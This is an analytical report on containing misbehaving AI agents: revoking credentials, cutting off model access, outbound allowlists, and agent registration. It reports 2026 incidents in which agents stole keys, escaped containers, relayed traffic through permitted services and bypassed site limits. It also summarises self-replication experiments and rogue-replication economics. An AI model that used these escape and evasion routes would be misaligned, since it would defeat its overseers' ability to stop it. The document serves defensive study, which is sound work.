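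The case also differs from the others in the table because nobody had asked the model to hack anything. Unwanted actions on real systems can therefore also happen outside cyber tests with the safety filters off. But submitting a form is far milder than a break-in, and the test made it likely by sending a model to random live pages with instructions to do something there. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

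### Credentials that nobody has listed

A company that has identified the right agent still needs to know which credentials that agent holds. A credential inventory lists who issued each credential, who uses it, what it permits, which programs depend on it and how to cancel it. For the office assistant, the inventory would include the calendar token, the browser session and the mailbox.

The cloud key would be missing from the list, but it appears in the transcript of the run in which the assistant found it. A company that keeps transcripts can search them for keys and passwords and add these to the list. noze reports that in Hugging Face's investigation, a simple search of the logs recovered only 25 per cent of the secrets that a more thorough reconstruction found. A company that stopped after the simple search might have left the other stolen credentials in use. The intrusion's 17,600 actions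 were too many to reconstruct by hand, so Hugging Face used AI tools to decode them and list the credentials.

Many credentials are already public before any agent looks for them. GitGuardian searches code on GitHub for passwords, keys and tokens that programmers have published by accident. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that 64 per cent of the credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 had still not been revoked in 2026. According to Cankurt's *Secrets Sprawl Statistics 2026*, they were retested in January 2026.

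In the previous year's edition, the share still active was 70 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later*. If both figures describe the same credentials, fewer than one in ten of those that worked in the earlier test had stopped working by the next one.

GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming figures. Its method probably makes owners look slower to cancel credentials than they are, because the sample excludes credentials cancelled before the first test. The retest also covers only credentials that GitGuardian can check, and it says about 46 per cent of critical secrets come from vendors that offer no way to check them. A key that still works may also give access only to an abandoned test account.

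Even a much lower percentage would leave many credentials for agents to find. Cankurt counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, and cites a scan by the security company Truffle Security that found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents found their 14 user credentials in such a dataset.

### Why owners hesitate

Owners sometimes leave a credential they know has leaked valid because they do not know what else depends on it. The developer who created the cloud key may have left the company, and the nightly backup may be only one of several programs that use it. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 24 per cent of respondents said they take more than a day to replace or revoke a credential after a possible leak, and 30 per cent said they take more than a day just to assess a serious leak.

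The decision can be put as a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the probability that an agent is misusing the credential, *h* the harm if the owner does nothing, and *c* the cost of the interruption. Revoking is worthwhile when *ph* is greater than *c*, or

*p* > *c*/*h*

Suppose misuse of the room calendar would cost the company $50,000, and stopping all twenty copies of the assistant would cost $20,000. The company should revoke the shared token only if it is more than 40 per cent sure of misuse. If each copy had its own token, stopping one would cost $1,000, and the threshold would fall to 2 per cent. These amounts are invented, but the threshold falls whenever a revocation interrupts fewer legitimate tasks.

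Separate credentials also make it easier to estimate *p*. The company can now see from the log that one copy made all the deletions, and can compare that copy's record with those of the other nineteen. IANS recommends collecting agents' logs in one place because repeated small probes by different runs may look suspicious only when someone sees them together.

The drawback is that there are more credentials to manage. Twenty assistants with four credentials each need eighty entries in the inventory, and somebody has to cancel an assistant's four when its work ends. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that tokens can stay valid long after a company has shut down the agent that used them. If several copies use the same stolen key, they again appear in the log as one user.

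### What automatic detection adds

Software raised the first alarm in several of the faster cases. At AISI, the alarm came from general security monitoring not designed to watch agents. AISI is now adding monitoring that follows each evaluation as it runs and can block actions outside the evaluation's scope.

Monitoring inside the harness has an advantage over monitoring the network because it follows a particular run, so an alert immediately identifies both the misconduct and the agent responsible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The run ends before anyone has worked out which credentials it held, and those credentials stay valid until someone revokes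 them.

The evidence for such systems comes mostly from incidents their developers already knew about, so the systems may do less well on new kinds of behaviour. When Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents, the new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The filter that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three main incidents. A third set of monitors, which checks transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worries Anthropic most. OpenAI likewise used hindsight from its investigation to improve its monitoring of agents' reasoning, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

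Too few incidents are known to give precise rates, either. If a monitor catches all three incidents in a random sample, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37 per cent, because a monitor with that rate would catch all three about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

False alarms matter as much when serious misconduct is rare. A monitor that wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand would have raised about 481,000 false alarms in Anthropic's large search, which found four real incidents. People cannot review that many quickly, so the owner has to let software act on alerts or accept a longer delay. Automatic action is less disruptive when each agent has its own credentials, because a mistaken revocation then interrupts one run instead of every agent that shares the token.

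## Cutting off the computation that runs the model

An owner who cannot list all of an agent's credentials can also stop it by cutting off its access to the model. The agent takes a new step only when a model produces one, and access to the model requires a credential that someone can withdraw. The office assistant's harness, for example, sends the assistant's notes and latest results to the model's provider with an API key. If the company cancels that key, no model reads the notes, even though they still contain the cloud key.

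Cutting off the computation that runs the model is the best answer to the doubts about revocation. Each round in the calculation of what an agent can reach requires a model to choose actions and use what they obtain. Without a model, there are no further rounds, so the owner can keep the agent from using a stolen password or an outside account even if the owner doesn't know that either exists.

Whether anyone can withdraw the model depends on whose machines it runs on.

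### A model on its developer's machines

The provider of a hosted model both issues the key and checks it, so the revocation doesn't have to reach a separate service. The harness's next request should fail, usually within seconds. The agent's owner can cancel the key, the provider can suspend the customer's account, and the developer can withdraw the model from everyone, as OpenAI did with its research model in July 2026. Each step stops more copies of the agent than the one before, but also interrupts more people who have done nothing wrong.

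The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that this measure works. The agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had stolen keys, forged tokens and opened accounts, but they all depended on models that somebody else was running, and they stopped when their runs ended. AISI also isolated the machines involved and disabled internal access to its most capable models, so staff could not start new runs on them.

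To use this measure, someone must know which provider to contact and which account is involved. Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind the July intrusion, so it could not have asked for the model to be switched off. The provider can see every request, so it may notice misconduct that both the owner and the victim miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all use of that model with tools, and that its internal system alerts staff who can stop the work. OpenAI also found that the model could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers asked it to sabotage a task.

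An agent can also change models by sending the same notes to a different provider, which requires little more than a new address and key. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that some model services accept cryptocurrency, so an agent with money might not need a bank account to pay for one. The new model might refuse to continue the work, but the owner cannot count on that. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI running on a different model picked up and used the signing key that earlier agents had left behind.

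### An open-weight model on rented machines

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without contacting its developer, so the developer has no key to cancel. If the model runs on a rented machine, the company renting it out can still switch the machine off.

Suppose the office assistant used the company's cloud key, before anyone cancelled its model key, to start a server with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run large models), put an open-weight model on it and copied its harness and notes there. Cancelling the model key would then stop only the original assistant. The copy would be on the company's own cloud account, so an administrator who found the server could shut it down in minutes. If the assistant had instead rented the server under another name, the company would have to persuade the hosting firm to shut it down, and the firm would first want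 to check that the complaint was genuine.

Cutting off an agent's computation takes much longer when copies of it run at several hosting companies. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which researchers gave a single instruction to an agent on a rented machine in Canada. The agent broke into a machine in the United States that the researchers had prepared, copied its model and harness there and started the copy. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy did the same to a machine in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The four machines came from three hosting companies, and switching off the first machine would have left three working copies.

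### Machines that the agent or its backer controls

A model is hardest to cut off when it runs on machines whose operator doesn't know about the agent or won't switch them off. The agent may have broken into the machines, or a backer who wants it to keep running may have bought them. The owner of a hacked machine can disconnect it after noticing the intrusion. A backer's machine keeps running until the backer gives up, an internet provider disconnects it, or the authorities seize it.

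| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's machines | the agent's owner, the provider or the developer | at the next request, once they know which account to block |
| Rented machines | the customer or the hosting company | minutes after one of them decides to act |
| Hacked machines | the owner of each machine | after that owner notices |
| A backer's own machines | the backer, an internet provider or the authorities | after someone finds the machines and has the power to act |

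Revoking other credentials still matters in the last two cases. A copy of the assistant on a machine in a basement can keep running as long as the machine has electricity, but it cannot change the manager's calendar without access to the calendar service or help from someone who has that access.

### What carries on without a model

Cutting off the model does not stop what is already under way. The queue worker would still carry out the twelve cancellations. Servers and published code would keep running, and a colleague might still act on the assistant's last email.

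But these leftovers do only what the agent had already arranged and can't adapt. If the calendar rejects the cancellations, the worker reports an error and does not try the browser instead. If the colleague writes back to ask whether the manager is really ill, she gets no answer. The company can therefore work through the transcript and deal with the leftovers one at a time.

The exception is anything left behind that could get a model running again. A scheduled job could restart the harness the next morning with a different model key, or on a server that has its own model. The company should therefore look for such jobs before it deals with the meeting-room bookings.

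### RepliBench and the steps that failed in 2025

An agent that wants to escape the first case has to get a model running somewhere else and keep it running. RepliBench, AISI's 2025 benchmark for self-copying, has 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover four stages of this:

1. obtaining money and computing;
2. obtaining a copy of the model's weights;
3. installing the copy on new machines;
4. keeping it running there.

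Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best among the models in the original study. A chart in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows that it and GPT-4o scored high on obtaining computing resources but less consistently on the other stages. Claude was more likely than not to succeed within ten tries in 15 task families, but in only nine when it faced the hardest version of each task.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60 per cent. The strongest models were best at simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on new machines and to stay there.

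These scores overstate how likely a model was to complete the whole sequence, because RepliBench tested the four stages separately. An agent with an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each stage would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). RepliBench also simulated many of the services. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, still named identity checks at cloud providers as a step that models could not reliably pass.

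### Copying a whole system in 2026

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the later stages in one continuous task. An agent had to break into another machine, copy a model and harness to it, start the model and get it to answer. The Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not access their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

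Some runs ended immediately because the model refused the task. Air and colleagues leave these runs out of their main results, but the refusals matter for estimating how often an instruction leads to a working copy.

| Model | Working copy, refusals left out | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
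| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The Claude models rarely failed to break in. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse. It copied the weights in 32 of those runs and started the software that serves the model in 26, but the copy answered in only six. Three months later, Opus 4.6 got a copy to answer in 29 of 36 runs. Models had struggled with this stage in RepliBench, but the best model now usually completed it, at least on these machines.

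The smallest successful models may matter more for containment than the best ones. Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4 when neither refused, and it runs on a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. An agent that takes such a model with it loses a lot of ability, but it doesn't need a developer's permission or a large cluster.

The experiment made the task easier in several ways. Each target had one simple weakness and no defences, and its web application contained the login details for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do. The researchers told the agents which machine to attack and made sure it had suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues expect that the main obstacle on the real internet would be finding reachable, poorly protected machines with such GPUs. The agents also had explicit instructions to copy themselves, so the results do not show that a model would try this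 on its own. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations by the end of 2025.

Nobody was trying to stop the agents, either. A defender could look for large file transfers, unusual GPU use and network scanning. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, which would take 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. But companies that work with AI move files this large every day. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while a 2024 industry report that Air and colleagues cite gives a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

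The July intrusions involved some conditions that this experiment lacked. OpenAI's agents found their own way into production systems with real defenders, but they kept using the models that OpenAI was running for them. An agent that combined their ability to break in with the ability shown in this experiment would be close to the third case.

### What developers and evaluators reported in 2026

Air and colleagues explain that OpenAI moved self-copying from its tracked capabilities to a research category, so it no longer affects release decisions. Anthropic's 2026 policy dropped it from the thresholds that trigger a higher level of security. The companies' system cards therefore give mostly indirect evidence about self-copying.

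OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the models could find vulnerabilities but not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. In September, it rated GPT-6 Astra at its highest level of cyber capability, "Critical". With the right tools and access, that model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This makes hacked machines easier to get, but it doesn't show that the model could keep a copy of itself running for months, or that it would try to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, which is evidence about the model's inclinations, not its ability to keep running elsewhere.

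METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closest to a direct answer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the company's security measures, though it expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its private information, so poor results might not have become public.

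A rogue deployment inside a developer is a harder version of the first case, because the developer owns the machines and can switch the agents off but does not know they are running. Anthropic treats this as a separate risk from a model copying its weights outside the company. A developer can look for rogue deployments by checking that every job on its machines belongs to somebody. To guard against a model copying its weights out, it has to protect them, as OpenAI now does by encrypting Astra's weights and restricting who can access them.

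### METR's analysis of rogue replication

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024), summarised by Longterm Wiki, looks further ahead, to agents that no person or organisation controls and that use their income to buy more computing. METR found no "decisive barriers" to such agents growing until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. This conclusion depends on three assumptions, and later evidence affects each differently.

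The first is that agents could earn enough. METR calculated that agents with 5 per cent of the market for business email scams, in which criminals trick companies into sending them money, would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That would pay for a very large operation. Two H100s, which are faster Nvidia chips, cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent according to Air and colleagues, so 10,000 H100s would cost about $220 million to $350 million a year. METR's researchers disagreed about whether agents of minimal ability would ever grow beyond that size.

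But income remains the weakest of the three assumptions. The 5 per cent is a supposition, and no published test has shown an agent capturing any such share. The experiments on phishing and persuasion make it more plausible that agents could deceive people for money, but Claude Mythos 5 could not raise the money for one phone number.

The second assumption is that agents could get GPUs without a legal identity, for example by buying retail hardware or renting through shell companies. Air and colleagues' later experiment makes this assumption less demanding, because it suggests that an agent could need only one GPU and might take over a machine instead of paying for it. A large population of agents would still need far more hardware than an agent is likely to find unprotected.

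The third is that agents as skilled as human security experts could hide their computing so well that the authorities could not practically find it and shut it down. This kind of skill has grown much faster than expected. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend.

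An agent that is good at breaking in may still be bad at hiding. In July, one of AISI's agents used an anonymity network to get around GitHub's restrictions, and that traffic set off the institute's alarm. The agents in the 2026 incidents mostly ignored human investigators, so nobody knows how long an agent that tried to hide could avoid detection.

### Can an agent pay its own way?

Qu and colleagues examine what would happen if an agent could cover its own costs, and describe four levels of independence. At the first, a person pays for everything, and shutting down the process or revoking credentials is supposed to stop the agent. At the second, the agent earns enough to cover its costs but still depends on a particular host. At the third, it can start copies elsewhere, and at the fourth, it can also revise its own code and strategy when conditions change.

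An agent reaches the second level when its expected income over some period at least equals its costs:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*inf + *C*tool + *C*cloud + *C*tx + *C*retry

Here *R* is income, and the costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work.

An agent running Qwen3.6-27B on one rented A100 would have paid $1 to $2 an hour for the chip in May 2026, or $730 to $1,460 for a 730-hour month. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If the agent could sustain those earnings, it would make roughly $870 a month.

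| | Per month |
|---|---|
| Income from blog posts | $870 |
| Rent for one A100 at $1 an hour | $730 |
| Rent for one A100 at $2 an hour | $1,460 |
| Rent for the two H100s that the larger Qwen model needs | $3,650 to $5,840 |

The agent breaks even at a rent of about $1.19 an hour, before paying for tools, fees or failed attempts. At the cheapest rent it has $140 a month left for those costs, and at $2 an hour it loses $590 a month. The income figure is also high. It comes from one developer's account of one week, a person had set the agent up, and a small model might not write posts that earn as much.

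Freelance work looked worse when researchers measured it. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, Qu and colleagues report that a leading agent completed 2.5 per cent to a professional standard. If each job pays $200, the agent earns an average of $5 per attempt and needs 146 attempts a month to pay the cheapest rent, which leaves five hours of machine time for each. With a success rate of 25 per cent, it would need only 15 attempts. The benchmark result dates from 2025, and newer models probably do better. But clients and freelance websites may ban a worker who fails three times out of four.

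An agent could spend less by paying a provider for each request instead of renting a GPU around the clock. But its model would then run on the provider's machines, and the provider could refuse to serve it. Much of the extra money spent on a private GPU therefore pays for independence from the provider, which is the party that can stop the agent fastest.

The developer may also be able to stop an agent by cutting off its money. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which all copies share one wallet, each copy has its own, or each has its own and passes some of its surplus to the developer. If the copies share a wallet, the developer can cut off funding to all of them at once by withdrawing the money. Copies with their own wallets keep whatever they have earned.

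### Copying faster than anyone can shut the copies down

A self-funding agent on one server still ends when the host switches that server off. To survive, it has to start copies at least as fast as others remove them. Qu and colleagues write this as

λspawn > λtakedown

where the first term is the rate at which new working copies appear and the second the rate at which existing ones disappear.

The blog-writing agent would struggle to make copies faster than it lost them. It would have at most $140 left over each month, so it would need more than five months to save the first month's rent for a second server. The number of copies would grow only if the average copy survived longer than that. A second copy would also have to find new readers, since another 2,000 posts on the same subjects would probably earn less than the first 2,000.

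Hacked machines change the result because the agent doesn't pay for them. If a copy took an hour to make and survived for ten days, it would have time for 240 attempts, and even a 6 per cent success rate would give it about 14 successors. The 6 per cent figure is the rate in the third round of Air and colleagues' laboratory chain, when the agents did not refuse. The estimate assumes that nobody reacts and that there is an endless supply of weakly protected machines with good GPUs, which there is not. A growing population is also easier to notice, and the first owner to discover a copy can warn the others what to look for.

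Qu and colleagues consider the objection that cloud companies and governments will prevent such agents by controlling the infrastructure. They reply that this control affects how common the agents are but cannot prevent them entirely, since copies can move between providers and countries. They are probably right about the whole internet over many years. An owner trying to stop one particular agent now has less reason to give up, because an agent that has not yet copied itself still depends on a single model key.

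## Refusing every request that is not positively authorised

Under default refusal, the owner lists what an agent may do, and a checkpoint refuses every other request. The owner doesn't have to identify what to stop, as revoking credentials and withdrawing the model both require. Revocation fails when the agent holds a credential that nobody has listed, and withdrawing the model fails when the agent runs on machines its owner cannot switch off.

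Saltzer and Schroeder called this idea fail-safe defaults in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If an owner forgets to list a permitted service, legitimate work stops and the owner soon gets a complaint, whereas a credential forgotten during a revocation leaves access open and the owner may never find out.

Suppose the company runs the office assistant on a machine that can connect only to the calendar, the office suite and the mail server. The assistant still has the cloud key in its notes, but its requests to the cloud host never leave the company's network, even if nobody at the company knows that the key exists.

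In the earlier notation, open(*H*) is the set of actions that services will accept with the credentials *H*. If *P* is the set of actions the checkpoint permits, the agent can bring about only

open(*H*) ∩ *P*

An unknown credential enlarges open(*H*), but it lets the agent do something new only if it opens an action inside *P*. Default refusal does not replace revocation, because it still allows actions inside *P*. For example, the assistant can keep cancelling meetings until someone removes the calendar from the list or revokes the token.

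### Limits on outbound traffic

The owner can place the checkpoint at the edge of its own network:

1. The agent runs on an isolated machine whose only connection leads to a gateway, a program that forwards permitted traffic.
2. The gateway looks up the destination of each request in the owner's list and drops the request if the destination is missing.
3. For listed destinations, the gateway can also check the operation. It might let the assistant read documents but not share them outside the company.

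The isolation has to hold against an agent that attacks it. Many companies isolate programs in containers, which share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents escaped a container on 19 July through a publicly known kernel flaw and took control of the host machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that breaks that kernel still has another barrier to cross. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code.

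An agent that takes over a machine can switch off any safeguards running on it. *Law at the Speed of AI* mentions an Nvidia product, launched in September 2026, that runs on separate hardware and can quarantine an escaping agent.

The agent must also be unable to change the boundary. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create new entry points in OpenAI's cloud, which may have exposed some internal systems to internet traffic. OpenAI has since added controls meant to stop workloads from changing their own network limits.

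### Gateways that hold the keys

A gateway can hold the agent's credentials as well as its list of destinations. The harness sends a request with no token to move the ten o'clock meeting. The gateway adds the calendar token, forwards the request and passes the reply back.

The assistant never sees the token, so it cannot save it in its notes, post it for other agents or send it to a copy of itself elsewhere. The company can also cut off access without waiting for the calendar service, by deleting the assistant's entry at the gateway. The assistant's next request then fails, even if the token is self-contained and valid for another 50 minutes.

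Holding the keys in a gateway doesn't prevent their misuse. Like the compiler at Tymshare, the gateway is a deputy with permissions the requester lacks. If it adds the token to every calendar request, the assistant can delete the whole calendar without having the token. The gateway therefore also has to check which operation each request would perform.

Credentials that the agent finds need separate treatment. Suppose the assistant reads a colleague's calendar password in a document. The calendar is on the list, so a simple gateway would forward a request that carries the colleague's password. To prevent this, the gateway must remove any credential the agent supplies and attach only its own. It should also remove credentials from replies, since OpenAI's agents captured some tokens from a service's replies.

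To make these checks, the gateway must decrypt traffic that is normally encrypted all the way to the service. That makes the gateway an attractive target, because an attacker who takes it over can use every key it holds.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

After the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic concluded that its evaluations had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. When an outside firm's configuration was wrong, little else prevented the model from reaching the internet.

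Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default. The only permitted outside connection is to the model's own API, and the API keys stay outside the environment. Testers should verify these restrictions before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

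Prompts should now tell the model not to access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. The second wording becomes false if somebody misconfigures the network, as happened with Mythos 5.

Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software to reach outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. On this evidence, a mistake in the list of authorised requests is at least as worrying for owners as an agent that breaks through a correct list.

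Anthropic began a broader security effort in April, before the incidents. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, required internal services to verify each other's identities, and retired some shared services. It also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights or customer data.

Most of OpenAI's changes came after the intrusion. It is restricting outbound traffic from its research clusters to approved destinations. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service. If a task needs web content, they must use a service that supplies cached copies. Separate layers at the sandbox and the cluster enforce these limits.

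Both companies gave up a good deal of work to make these changes:

- Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models, and its own for a shorter time. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August.
- In the effort that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features for a time.
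- OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, many workloads involving its Astra models were still waiting to move to the new environments.
- OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, as OpenAI later reported.
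- OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the model use it watches. A workload that occupies 1,000 chips would need about 200 more for monitoring.

These costs include monitoring and other security work, so they overstate the cost of an outbound allowlist alone. Most of the delay came from rebuilding systems designed without such limits. A company that starts with a short allowlist avoids that rebuilding.

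Anthropic's decision in October to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations also has a drawback, because until access returns, they cannot measure how its models use the live web, where many customers use them. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, says the cut-off will last until the company is confident it can control its agents. Anthropic also acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

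In an ordinary company, this policy makes an agent less useful in smaller ways. If the office assistant can reach only three permitted sites, it cannot look up a train or find a restaurant for a business lunch until somebody approves each new site. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* points out that agents are useful because nobody has to foresee every step, which makes it hard to limit their access in advance to what they need. If people instead receive thousands of approval requests, they start approving by reflex, and the list of permitted sites ends up containing whatever the agent asked for.

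### A listed service as the way out

The agents at OpenAI reached the internet through Artifactory, a service they were allowed to use. OpenAI explains that Artifactory had internet access only to fetch packages, but the agents used it to send other requests.

An owner therefore has to consider what the listed services can reach. Write *S*₀ for the services on the list and relay(*S*) for everything those services can contact on a requester's behalf. Then

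*S*ₙ₊₁ = *S*ₙ ∪ relay(*S*ₙ)

and the agent may be able to reach whatever is in the set once it stops growing. For OpenAI's sandboxes, *S*₀ contained an internal package store, and *S*₁ contained the public internet.

The boundary therefore works only if no listed service will, by design or through a flaw, do for the agent what the owner has forbidden the agent to do. Owners can check a service's design, but they can't check for flaws that nobody has discovered, and the agents found several of those in Artifactory. A second firewall with the same list wouldn't have helped, since it would also have let the agents through to Artifactory.

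A service that only returns stored copies of pages is safer because it does not contact the internet when an agent requests one. OpenAI's new service is close to this for high-risk workloads. Other research workloads may use it to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves them case by case, so the software can still reach the internet, and safety still depends on its restrictions working.

Agents can also exchange messages through an allowed service. Programs that the agents had planted on Hugging Face's machines fetched new commands every five seconds from a public Hugging Face dataset. A strict outbound allowlist might not have stopped this, because it would almost certainly have included Hugging Face's own platform.

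Other users of a listed service may be at risk too. On 9 July, an agent got Artifactory to store software of the agent's choosing under the name of a trusted package. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it.

At the office, the main concern is the mail server. While it is on the list, the assistant can email a colleague and ask them to cancel a meeting. The company could allow mail only to staff, or allow only standard invitations, but an assistant that cannot write to people is of little use for arranging meetings.

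All of this assumes the agent runs on machines behind the boundary. A copy on a backer's computer sends its traffic straight to the internet, so only the service that receives its requests can refuse them.

### How a service could recognise an agent

Most services already refuse requests for private data that lack a credential. But many let strangers open accounts, and few can tell whether a customer is a person or a program. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns that agents often act "indistinguishably from users", and recommends that each agent prove its own identity and the identity of the person it acts for.

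*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could then look up details such as its safety certifications, its incident history or whom to contact to have it shut down. Hugging Face lacked this kind of information in July, when it could not tell whose agents were on its machines. Chan and colleagues consider identifiers most warranted where AI systems could have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people.

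An identifier proves nothing if any program can copy it. A group of internet engineers is therefore working on signed agent traffic, often called Web Bot Auth:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. The operator's software signs parts of each request, including the name of the site it is for and the time at which the signature expires.
3. The receiving site obtains the public key and checks the signature.
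4. The site admits, limits or refuses the request according to what it thinks of the operator.

OpenAI has signed the web requests of its ChatGPT agent in this way since 2025. The signature shows which operator sent the request, so a site can complain to the operator or block all its agents. However, an agent that isn't doing what its user wants still sends requests with a valid signature until the operator stops signing them.

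"Know your agent" checks would go further by vetting software before it can transact, much as banks check new customers. Gong treats these checks as part of a system that also defines what an agent may do, when a human must step in and who is liable. A check at sign-up is not enough, because each economically important step should stay within the mandate from the person or firm the agent represents. Regulated finance is still building the necessary frameworks.

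The strength of any such scheme depends on who can register, because refusing programs without an identity achieves little if an unknown program can obtain one in a second. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes how the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, relied on a method that lets any program register itself and receive credentials. This made it easy to connect new agents but also produced large numbers of anonymous clients.

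### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, contains the most ambitious plan for registration. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) combines a registry with contracts that software can evaluate. AULA is meant to establish who is legally responsible for what an agent does. Existing technical standards can't do this, though they can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system.

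Under AULA, the company would register the office assistant as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or organisation, here the company itself. It would attach a "smart legal instrument", a contract or similar document with clauses that a program can apply. One clause might let the assistant move meetings but cancel no more than three a day. Software would check each act against these clauses when the assistant attempts it, and another clause could add the laws that apply at that moment to the check. The company would stop the assistant by revoking its authority under the scheme.

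On the morning of the cancellations, the assistant's calendar token was valid, so an ordinary service would have accepted every request. A service applying the three-a-day clause would have refused the fourth request.

AULA also covers self-copying. The paper counts an agent's copy of itself as an AI agent, so the copy would need its own registry entry. If the assistant copied itself to a rented server outside the delegation rules, the copy should hold no credential under the scheme. Any service that admitted only registered agents would refuse it, even if the company did not know the copy existed.

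This holds only if the agent cannot copy its credential along with itself. Air and colleagues' agents copied their harness together with the model, so a token stored in the harness would have been copied too. The service would then treat the copy as a registered agent. To prevent that, the credential has to stay in a gateway or depend on a key in secure hardware that the agent can use but not copy.

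#### Services that do not take part

The refusal works only at services that have joined the scheme. An unregistered copy could look for services that don't require registration, just as Mythos 5 looked for an email provider that didn't require a phone number. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists participants outside the framework among its limits.

In response, the paper proposes making registration a condition of taking part in the economy, through an independent registry in which governments have a role. It also predicts that liability will push companies to join. It argues that published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions, so a responsible director could not deploy one without a way to limit and revoke its authority. Courts may soon test part of this reasoning. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had developed and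 tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

Liability is likely to persuade banks, employers and large software companies to refuse unregistered agents, but it will have less effect on a criminal's mail server or a small service abroad. Partial adoption would still help. If the company's bank, calendar and cloud host all refused unregistered agents, the copy could open accounts elsewhere but couldn't reach the company's money or data through those services.

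Switching to this policy could be difficult. According to the paper, most organisations already have agents working without their approval. A service that suddenly refused every unregistered agent would disrupt many of its customers' work, so services would probably begin by allowing exceptions, which an escaped copy could also use.

#### Agents that pose as people

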